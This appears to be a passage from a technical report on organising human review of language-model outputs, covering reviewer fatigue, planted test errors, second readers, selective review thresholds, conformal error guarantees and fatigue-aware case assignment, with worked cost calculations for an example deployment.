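American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports a survey of 230 US bank professionals, who were most likely to name automation bias as the greatest human risk to their AI safety framework (34%). This figure reflects their concern and doesn't show how many errors got through.

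Operators can test whether their own reviewers catch fewer errors as a shift goes on by planting known errors at random times and comparing the catch rates in the first and last hours. This test is best done before paying for remedies, because the results from mammogram readers show that even a widely expected decline may not exist.

### Breaks and rotation

Mackworth found that volunteers who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their initial performance. This is good evidence that breaks help in a task where signals vanish quickly. The English screening trial gives less reason to expect that additional breaks would help people who already read in short batches.

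Breaks also cost money. If each reviewer in the example deployment rests for ten minutes of every paid hour, the operator needs 58 reviewers on duty instead of 48, which adds about $2,670 a day. At $50 per error, reviewers would have to catch 53 more errors a day to cover that cost. Their catch rate would have to rise by about 11 percentage points, which is roughly the whole decline that Mackworth saw. This calculation excludes the breaks that labor law and decency require, which the operator pays for anyway.

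Rotation moves people to another task before their attention fades. Mitchell and colleagues suggest switching reviewers between different jobs, or between doing the same job with and without AI. With the second option, a support agent who answers some customers unaided also keeps learning what the right answers are. These are proposals, so an operator who tries rotation should compare the share of errors reviewers catch before and after. Rotation may add little expense if the reviewers have other useful work.

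### Planted errors with feedback

Airport security services insert images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags and afterward tell screeners whether they spotted them. This measures screeners' performance and may also improve it by making weapons seem more common.

Limited evidence suggests that reviewers' detection can be improved. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a study in which newly trained airport screeners examined five sets of bags, with weapons rare in all but the fourth. The screeners found a larger share of the weapons in the fourth set, and they kept some of that advantage in the fifth, when weapons were rare again.

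In an earlier series of experiments, Wolfe and colleagues tested seven remedies and only bursts of this kind worked, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Slowing searchers down did not help, nor did having two people search together. Searchers received feedback during the bursts but not during the long stretches between them. The bursts also raised the number of false alarms, as one would expect if they make people more willing to object.

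A guide from CREST, a British research center on security threats, reports that short bursts spaced further apart work just as well. It also warns that planted images may not look real enough to change how common screeners think threats are. Likewise, a reviewer who recognizes a planted error as a test won't conclude from it that real errors are common.

Planted errors should resemble the ones the operator most wants to catch. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, people searched for a rare letter among similar ones, and occasional trials with a known target and feedback reduced their misses. When there were two possible targets, adding such trials for one target mainly reduced misses of that target. If the operator of a medical chatbot plants only wrong dates, reviewers may get better at checking dates but no better at noticing a dangerous dose.

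In the example deployment, planting 100 errors a day would cost about $133 a day in reading time. If the team caught a third of them, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate would be about 9 percentage points either way. Each reviewer would see only about two planted errors a day, so it would take months to measure an individual's catch rate reliably, and a week of results would be too little for a manager to judge anyone on.

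Planting a hundred errors a day would raise the share of faulty answers only from 5% to 5.9%, and raising it to 10% would take about 556 a day. Filtering out answers that are probably sound also raises the share, without adding any errors. Concentrating the planted errors in short bursts should keep reviewers more alert than spreading them evenly, though it will probably also increase false alarms.

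Software must remove every planted error after review, whatever the reviewer decided, so that it never reaches a user. Evans and colleagues made sure their fictitious patients never received an official interpretation for the same reason. The feedback should also be honest. In several papers, including *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, researchers improved detection by misleading people about how many targets they had missed. But Caruso and colleagues cite a mammogram experiment in which exaggerated feedback made readers too ready to see cancer. Employees who discover the deception may also stop believing any feedback.

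### A second independent reader

If one reviewer catches a third of the errors and a second reviewer's misses are independent of the first's, together they catch

1 − (2/3)² = 5/9,

or about 56%. How close a real team comes to this depends on why its members miss things. *Errors in visual search* concludes that misses are almost entirely random when the target is clearly visible. Another reader will then often see what the first one overlooked. When targets are hard to see, people tend to miss the same ones, so a second reader helps less.

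The same is likely to be true of text. Suppose each reviewer independently catches two thirds of the errors that anyone can spot, such as a misspelled name or a contradiction, but none of the errors that require knowledge they all lack. If the errors are split evenly between these two groups, one reviewer catches a third of all errors, two catch 44%, and no number of reviewers would catch more than 50%. A second reviewer with different training, or with access to a source, would help more than one with the same knowledge as the first.

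To keep the two readings independent, the second reader should also not see the first one's verdict, which could influence their own. Having people search in pairs did not solve the problem in Wolfe's experiments, perhaps because each person relied on the other.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* directly tested whether inserting catch trials, which are cases with a known answer, would find more cancers than having two people screen each image. The catch trials did not find more. Planted errors are still far cheaper than reading everything twice, which matters to an operator who can afford only one of the two.

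In the example deployment, a second reader for every answer would cost another $13,333 a day. If the first reader catches a share p of the errors and the second is equally good and independent, the second catches a further p(1 − p) of the errors. This is never more than a quarter, or 125 errors a day, and catching that many would save $6,250. Even in this best case, a second reading of everything would lose money unless the average error cost more than about $107. A second reading makes sense for a small set of answers with serious consequences, such as instructions about medication.

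### Judging before seeing the draft

Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers record their own view or decision before seeing the model's answer. This should reduce the kind of anchoring that the Greek teachers showed.

This method works better for decisions than for prose. Reviewers would save no time if they had to write a 300-token answer before reading the model's. But a physician could read a patient's message and mark it as urgent or routine before the draft appears. If the physician marks a child's symptoms as an emergency and the draft recommends fluids and rest, the software can flag the conflict. For a question about an insurance limit, the reviewer could look up the figure before comparing it with the answer.

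The main drawback of asking reviewers for a prior judgment is the time it takes, though it also causes some irritation. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI. If reviewers had to give a prior judgment on every routine answer, they would probably click through the question without thinking, so an operator should ask for one only when it can be short and a mistake would be serious.

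### Signs that review is failing

An operator who watches only the approval rate can't tell careful review from none at all, because both lead to a lot of approvals when most answers are sound. These signs are more informative:

- Review times fall while the approval rate stays the same.
- Reviewers spend no longer on complicated answers than on simple ones.
- They overrule the model less often toward the end of a shift, or from one month to the next.
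- They stop opening sources or asking for more information, even when the stakes rise.
- Approvals without a comment grow while commented reviews stay flat, as at the company that He and colleagues studied.
- Reviewers remain highly confident but miss errors that a later audit finds.
- They miss planted errors that they used to catch.

The first four come from Mitchell and colleagues, who offer them as measures to try, not as tested warning signs. Most also have an innocent explanation. Review times fall when people learn the job, and reviewers overrule the model less often when it improves. The mammogram readers in England got faster during each batch without missing significantly more cancers. Planted errors are the best way to tell the difference, because the operator knows how many there are and how hard they are to spot. If reviewers speed up but still catch the same share of planted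 errors, the faster pace is not a problem.

A very short review time is enough to show that the reviewer did not read the whole answer, as when someone approves a 300-token answer after 15 seconds. If this happens often, the operator should first check the workload, since a daily target of several hundred answers may leave reviewers no choice but to rush.

Reviewers who know that software is timing them can leave an answer open for a minute before approving it. Mitchell and colleagues warn about this and note that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which managers could later use to assess staff. Reporting results for the whole team reduces both risks. Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted in American Banker, similarly recommends planting errors from time to time and sharing the results anonymously with everyone.

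## Choosing which outputs a person reads

Someone who reviews every answer in the example deployment spends about 95% of the day on answers that are fine. Under selective review, a person reads only the outputs chosen by a score, a risk class or a random draw. This takes far fewer hours, and a larger share of the outputs reviewers read contain errors, which should make them more willing to object. But most of the errors the score misses go out unread.

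### Setting up the selection

An operator can set up selective review in six steps:

1. Draw a random trial set of real answers and have people check each one against sources.
2. Run the consistency check, or another detector, on the same answers.
3. Choose a threshold using half of the trial set and test it on the other half.
4. In daily use, send reviewers every answer above the threshold, plus every answer on subjects where a mistake would be serious.
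5. Have someone check a random share of the remaining answers against sources.
6. Repeat the first three steps whenever the model, its settings or the users' questions change.

An operator who can't check every answer against a source can usually check a few hundred. Checking a trial set of 1,000 answers at eight minutes each takes 133 hours and costs $5,333, less than half the cost of reviewing every answer for one day. But if 5% of the answers are faulty, the set contains only 50 errors. If the detector flags 24 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 34% to 62%. Splitting the set in two makes each estimate even less precise.

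### When reading an answer is worth the cost

Reviewing an answer pays when

p × L × q > c,

where p is the probability that the answer is faulty, L is the loss if the error escapes, q is the reviewer's catch rate and c is the cost of reading. In the example deployment, L is $50 and c is $1.33. With a catch rate of 80%, the break-even error probability is 1.33/(50 × 0.8), or 3.3%.

| Loss per escaped error | Break-even probability if reviewers catch 80% | Break-even probability if they catch a third |
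|---|---|---|
| $5 | 33% | 80% |
| $50 | 3.3% | 8% |
| $500 | 0.33% | 0.8% |
| $5,000 | 0.03% | 0.08% |

A mistake about an insurance limit could cost $5,000, so answers on that subject are worth reading even if only one in 1,000 is wrong. It therefore makes sense to send answers on some subjects to reviewers whatever the detector's score, though an answer about opening hours is rarely worth a reviewer's time.

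The catch rate matters as much as the other terms, because reading a doubtful answer achieves nothing if the reviewer can't tell whether it is wrong. Suppose reviewers have a fixed number of hours and must choose among these three invented cases:

| Answer | Error probability | Loss | Catch rate | Minutes | Expected saving per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A historical date, with no source at hand | 40% | $50 | 10% | 2 | $1 |
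| An account balance, with the customer's file open | 20% | $50 | 80% | 2 | $4 |
| A medication dose, checked in a reference book | 3% | $1,000 | 80% | 8 | $3 |

A queue sorted by error probability would put the date first, although checking it is the worst use of the reviewer's time. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) recommends ranking answers by the chance of error, whether a reviewer can act on it, the impact and the cost. In its benchmark, with a budget to review 20% of answers, this ranking nearly tied with ranking by risk alone on one measure of exposure to wrong answers. It did better on another measure, but that result depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error a reviewer can act on.

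If reviewers also wrongly change 1% of the correct answers they read, and each such mistake costs $50, the break-even probability in the example rises from 3.3% to about 4.5%.

### Selective and universal review in the example deployment

Suppose the consistency check flags 240 of the 300 errors that vary between samples, none of the 200 errors that repeat across samples, and 950 of the 9,500 correct answers. The review queue then holds 1,190 answers, of which 20% are wrong. Reading them takes 40 hours and needs six people, compared with 48 people to read every answer.

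| Daily result | Hours | Errors stopped | Cost of review | Loss from escaped errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | $0 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Queue only, 80% caught | 40 | 192 | $1,587 | $15,400 | $16,987 |
| Queue only, a third caught | 40 | 80 | $1,587 | $21,000 | $22,587 |
| Everything, 80% caught | 333 | 400 | $13,333 | $5,000 | $18,333 |
| Everything, a third caught | 333 | 167 | $13,333 | $16,667 | $30,000 |

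Sampling adds between $89 and $615 a day to the two queue rows, depending on discounts.

If reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the queue, they stop 192 of the 500 errors, so reviewing every output stops more only if reviewers then catch more than 38.4%. The physicians who reviewed AI drafts in Biro and colleagues' experiment caught a smaller share than that, and the programmers who looked for silent defects caught barely more. But the comparison is fair only if reviewers catch a larger share of errors when they read only the queue. If the catch rate is the same either way, reading everything stops more errors, because the queue contains fewer than half of them.

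A higher share of errors is unlikely to raise the catch rate from a third to 80% by itself. By interpolation from Wolfe and colleagues' baggage experiment, raising the share from 5% to 20% would cut misses only from about 20% to 12%. The time saved is probably more useful. Reviewers could spend eight minutes on each flagged answer instead of two, which would let them look up the doubtful fact, and the queue would still take 159 hours, less than half the time needed to review every answer. At an 80% catch rate, the daily total would then be $21,747, still better than no review.

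The 8,810 unflagged answers contain 260 errors, or 2.95%. If the average error costs $50, that rate is just below the 3.3% break-even point, so the operator should leave these answers unread apart from the audit and the high-stakes subjects. If the average error costs $500, the break-even point falls to 0.33% and every answer is worth reviewing. The unflagged answers would then be worth reviewing even if reviewers caught only a third of the errors in them.

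### Where to set the threshold

The queue's average error rate is a poor guide to the threshold. The operator should look at the answers that a lower threshold would add. With five samples, the score of a short answer is simply the number of samples that disagree with it, and the example's answers might divide like this:

| Samples that disagree | Faulty answers | Sound answers | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
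| 3 to 5 | 160 | 200 | 44% |
| 2 | 80 | 750 | 9.6% |
| 1 | 50 | 1,500 | 3.2% |
| 0 | 210 | 7,050 | 2.9% |

These figures give an AUROC of about 0.70. Pan and colleagues measured an average of 0.69 for their best five-sample score on small models, so the example doesn't assume an unusually good detector.

Flagging answers with at least two disagreements produces the queue of 1,190. Lowering the threshold to one disagreement would add 1,550 answers, which would cost $2,067 to read. Reviewers would stop 40 more errors, saving $2,000, so the operator would lose $67. However, 10.6% of the answers in the enlarged queue would be faulty, far above the break-even point, so an operator who looked only at that average would think the change worthwhile.

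### Equal accuracy, unequal review

Two models can make the same number of errors but need very different amounts of review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 AI agents and 750 clinical audit cases. In a typical case, the agent must determine whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It searches the patient's record and gives a verdict with a confidence percentage. Software accepts verdicts above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a clinician.

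If the software accepts a share s of the verdicts, a is the accuracy of the accepted ones and h is the accuracy after human review, the reliability of the whole system is

R = s × a + (1 − s) × h.

Chatrath and colleagues used half of the cases to find the threshold that met a reliability target with the least review. They then tested that threshold, unchanged, on the other half. A system qualified only if the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on R reached the target.

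GPT-5.4 gave the right verdict in 72.8% of the first half of the cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to review and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence better separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.681 compared with 0.601 for GPT-5.4. By the formula above, about 84% of the verdicts accepted from Sonnet 5 were right, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4. Accuracy and the detector's performance were almost unrelated across the 16 systems, so an operator choosing a model should compare both for each candidate.

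A signal with few distinct values can send more outputs to review than necessary. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to its errors. Yet 61.9% of Qwen's cases needed review, compared with 33.9% of MiniMax's. Qwen's nearest usable threshold overshot the target by 11 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence levels, and all of its cases had to go to a clinician. A consistency check with only five samples has the same weakness because it also produces few distinct values.

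The tests also show why a threshold needs a safety margin. With GLM-5.2, the policy sent only 10.9% of cases to review and reached 76.2% on the second half, but it didn't qualify because the lower confidence limit was 72.5%. When Chatrath and colleagues chose thresholds by aiming five points above each target, 95% of the resulting policies qualified across a range of targets, compared with 46% without the margin.

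No clinician reviewed these cases. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that human review would leave 90% of the escalated cases correct, so no policy could exceed 90% reliability. Under this assumption, every system needed human review of more than 90% of cases to reach a target of 85%. They calculated that the lowest review accuracy at which each policy would still qualify was 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4.

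Those figures include verdicts that were right before anyone reviewed them, so they are not catch rates. If Sonnet 5's accuracy was about the same on both halves, roughly 46% of its escalated verdicts were already right. Reviewers would then need to correct about 40% of the wrong verdicts to reach 67.7%, or about 82% to reach 90%, without spoiling any right ones. Correcting 40% is close to what reviewers achieved in the experiments on AI drafts and code, but the assumed 90% looks optimistic.

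### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal methods set a threshold that keeps the rate of undetected errors below a chosen limit. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) applies a conformal method to repeated sampling. The model rates how similar its own sampled answers are and gives no answer if the similarity is too low. An operator can send those questions to a reviewer instead.

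*Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) expresses the loss for each question as

(1 − a) × (1 − m),

where a is 1 if the model abstains and 0 if it answers, and m is 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. The loss is therefore 1 only when a wrong answer goes out. Suppose k of n trial answers are wrong and would pass a given threshold. The standard rule accepts that threshold if

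(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

and the operator uses the most lenient one that qualifies. The added 1 allows for the worst case, in which the next answer is also an error that passes.

With 1,000 trial answers in the proportions of the example, flagging answers with two or more disagreements lets 26 errors pass. This threshold meets a limit of 3%, since (26 + 1)/(1,000 + 1) is 2.7%. It is the highest threshold that does, because flagging only answers with three or more disagreements would let 34 errors pass. The consistency check cannot meet a limit of 2%. Flagging every answer with any disagreement still lets 21 errors pass, most of them repeated errors, so the operator can meet that limit only by sending every answer to review.

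The guarantee covers the probability that the next answer is both wrong and unflagged, averaged over possible trial sets. It is calculated as if every flagged answer were harmless, but reviewers miss some errors. In the example, about 3.1% of all answers are still wrong when they go out if reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the queue, and 4.2% are if they catch a third.

One category can also have a high error rate even when the average is low. For example, the overall rate can be below 3% with a rate of 1% on opening hours and 10% on insurance limits. An operator should therefore calibrate important categories separately, which takes more labels.

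*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses a stricter guarantee for language models that grade other models' answers. The guarantee limits, with a chosen level of confidence, the error rate among the verdicts the grader gives. Uncertain cases go to a web search and then, if doubt remains, to a human, though the experiments left out the cases that would have gone to a human. In the example, 26 of the 881 unflagged trial answers were wrong, a rate of 3.0%, but the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound is about 4.1%. The operator could therefore claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 4.1%, but not that it is below 3%.

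Both guarantees assume that trial and live answers are exchangeable, meaning that someone could shuffle them together without changing their statistical pattern. Real deployments can break this assumption in several ways:

- The questions change. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) tested a method that certifies the opening steps of a model's reasoning, with a risk limit of 5%. After calibration on arithmetic, the measured risk on grade-school word problems was 14.8%. In the opposite direction it was 5.1%, so the failure is hard to predict.
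- The model changes. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) calibrated a filter on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to Qwen3 4B. The share of true claims could fall below the target, especially when the target was high.
- The settings change. According to *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026), the same model can produce a different distribution of scores on the same inputs at another temperature, or after quantization, which stores its parameters with less precision to save memory.

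After any of these changes, the operator needs new labels and a new threshold. If only the estimated loss or the cost of review has changed, the operator can recalculate the threshold from the old labels.

### What a random audit can reveal

Reviewing flagged answers shows how many false alarms the detector raises but not how many errors it misses. To find that out, someone has to check a random sample of unflagged answers. Checking 200 a day at eight minutes each takes about 27 hours of reviewer time and costs about $1,070.

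If 2.95% of the unflagged answers are wrong, the audit of 200 will find about six errors. That is a rate of 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.1% to 6.4%, or about 100 to 570 missed errors a day. The detector's sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from 30% to 71%. The interval also includes the 3.3% break-even point, so one audit isn't enough to determine whether the unflagged answers are worth reviewing.

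After 30 days, the operator has 6,000 audited answers, and the interval narrows to roughly 2.5% to 3.4%, which still barely includes the break-even point. When a decision is this close, little money depends on it, and the audit is more valuable for detecting large changes. If a model update doubled the repeated errors to 400 a day, the operator would find about 73 errors in a week of audits instead of 41, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

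If a reviewer finds no errors in 200 answers, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.5% at 95% confidence, or about 130 errors a day.

Auditors must check sources, or they will approve believable errors and the estimate will be too low. The audit results are also good data for recalibration because they come from a random sample. Labels from the review queue alone would be unsuitable because they cover only the answers that the detector flagged.

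### When a missing flag looks like approval

People who see flags on some answers may assume that the others are correct, which is a form of automation bias. In the example, a reader who assumed this would miss more than half of the errors, because they are in unflagged answers.

Flags are most likely to do harm when reviewers read every output and use the flags only to guide their attention, because they may read the unflagged outputs less carefully. Suppose reviewers catch a third of the day's 500 errors without flags, or 167. With flags, they might catch 80% of the 240 flagged errors but only 10% of the other 260, for a total of 218. If they catch only 50% of the flagged errors, the total falls to 146, which is fewer than they would catch if the operator hid the flags.

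Something similar may have happened at the software company that He and colleagues studied, where written human comments became rarer as automated reviews spread. Developers may have treated the automated review as clearance, but the volume of changes also tripled, which could by itself explain the decline.

An operator can test for the problem by hiding the flags on a random half of the answers and comparing how many planted errors reviewers catch with and without flags. The operator can also mix the 200 audit answers, unmarked, into the queue before someone checks them against sources. Reviewers then can't tell why an answer reached them, and the operator learns how many unflagged errors they notice. About 18% of the answers in the queue would still contain errors.

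It is inaccurate to label an answer "verified" when it only agreed with five samples. A label like "no disagreement found" is accurate, but many users will probably still read it as approval, so it may be better to show no label.

### Matching answers to reviewers

The review rule so far uses the same catch rate for every reviewer. Learning-to-defer methods instead estimate, for each case, whether the software or a particular person is more likely to be right. If the software has a 70% chance of being right about a case, one reviewer has a 60% chance and a second has an 85% chance, the case goes to the second reviewer.

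On its own, this rule would send nearly every case to the best reviewer. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) adds limits on each person's workload. Its system, DeCCaF, uses one model to estimate whether the software is right and another to estimate whether each reviewer would be. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases at once to get the best expected result within everyone's limits.

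Assigning cases as a batch instead of one at a time can increase the expected number of correct decisions, even with only two reviewers who can each take one case. Suppose Ana is right on 90% of medication questions and 85% of billing questions, and Ben is right on 40% and 80%. If the billing question arrives first and goes to Ana, Ben gets the medication question, and the expected number of correct decisions is 0.85 + 0.40 = 1.25. Giving Ana the medication question and Ben the billing question raises it to 0.90 + 0.80 = 1.70.

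DeCCaF also accounts for some errors being more costly than others. Alves and colleagues tested it on bank account applications, setting the cost of a missed fraud at about 17.5 times that of a false alarm in the main scenario. It reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with the alternatives they tried. But the applications were synthetic, and so were the nine fraud analysts, whose error probabilities came from a formula.

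The data requirements are a bigger obstacle for most operators. DeCCaF needs only one reviewer's decision on each past case, but it was tested with about 2,900 decisions per analyst, all on cases with a known right answer. A team that reviews language model output seldom has 26,000 answers checked against sources. Such a team can get some of the benefit by sending medical questions to people with medical training and billing questions to people who know the accounts.

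DeCCaF assumes that reviewers are equally good all day. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, drop that assumption. Their system, FALCON, counts how many cases a person has already handled and uses the count when deciding who gets the next one. In the simulation, a reviewer first improves and then declines according to

w(n) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base)/(1 + e^(k(n − n₀))),

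where n is the number of cases handled, w is accuracy, k sets how steeply it falls, and n₀ is the midpoint of the decline. With one of their example settings (a peak of 0.95, a base of 0.5 and k = 0.09) and a midpoint of 100 cases, accuracy is 94% after 60 cases, 73% after 100 and 53% after 130. FALCON learns by trial and error to maximize accuracy while keeping the share of cases sent to people within set limits.

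On four collections of images, FALCON was 0.9 to 3.0 points more accurate than the best competing method, averaged over different amounts of human involvement. The advantage depended on how fast people tired. On one collection, after training for the specific fatigue pattern, it was 5.0 points when people's accuracy collapsed quickly and 0.8 points when their accuracy stayed high.

All of these reviewers were simulated, and they never recovered from fatigue during a session. Zhang and colleagues describe one test as a real-world human study, but it applied a fatigue curve from a 1997 experiment to simulated readers of colon tissue images. In that experiment, readers' detection on mammograms fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. The much larger English screening study found no significant decline within a batch, so an operator should measure how fast reviewers tire before building software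 to account for fatigue.

In the example deployment, the same answers would still be worth reading even if reviewers' catch rate fell from 80% in the morning to 50% by evening. That decline would raise the break-even error probability from 3.3% to 5.3%, but 9.6% of the least suspicious answers in the queue, those with two disagreements, are faulty.
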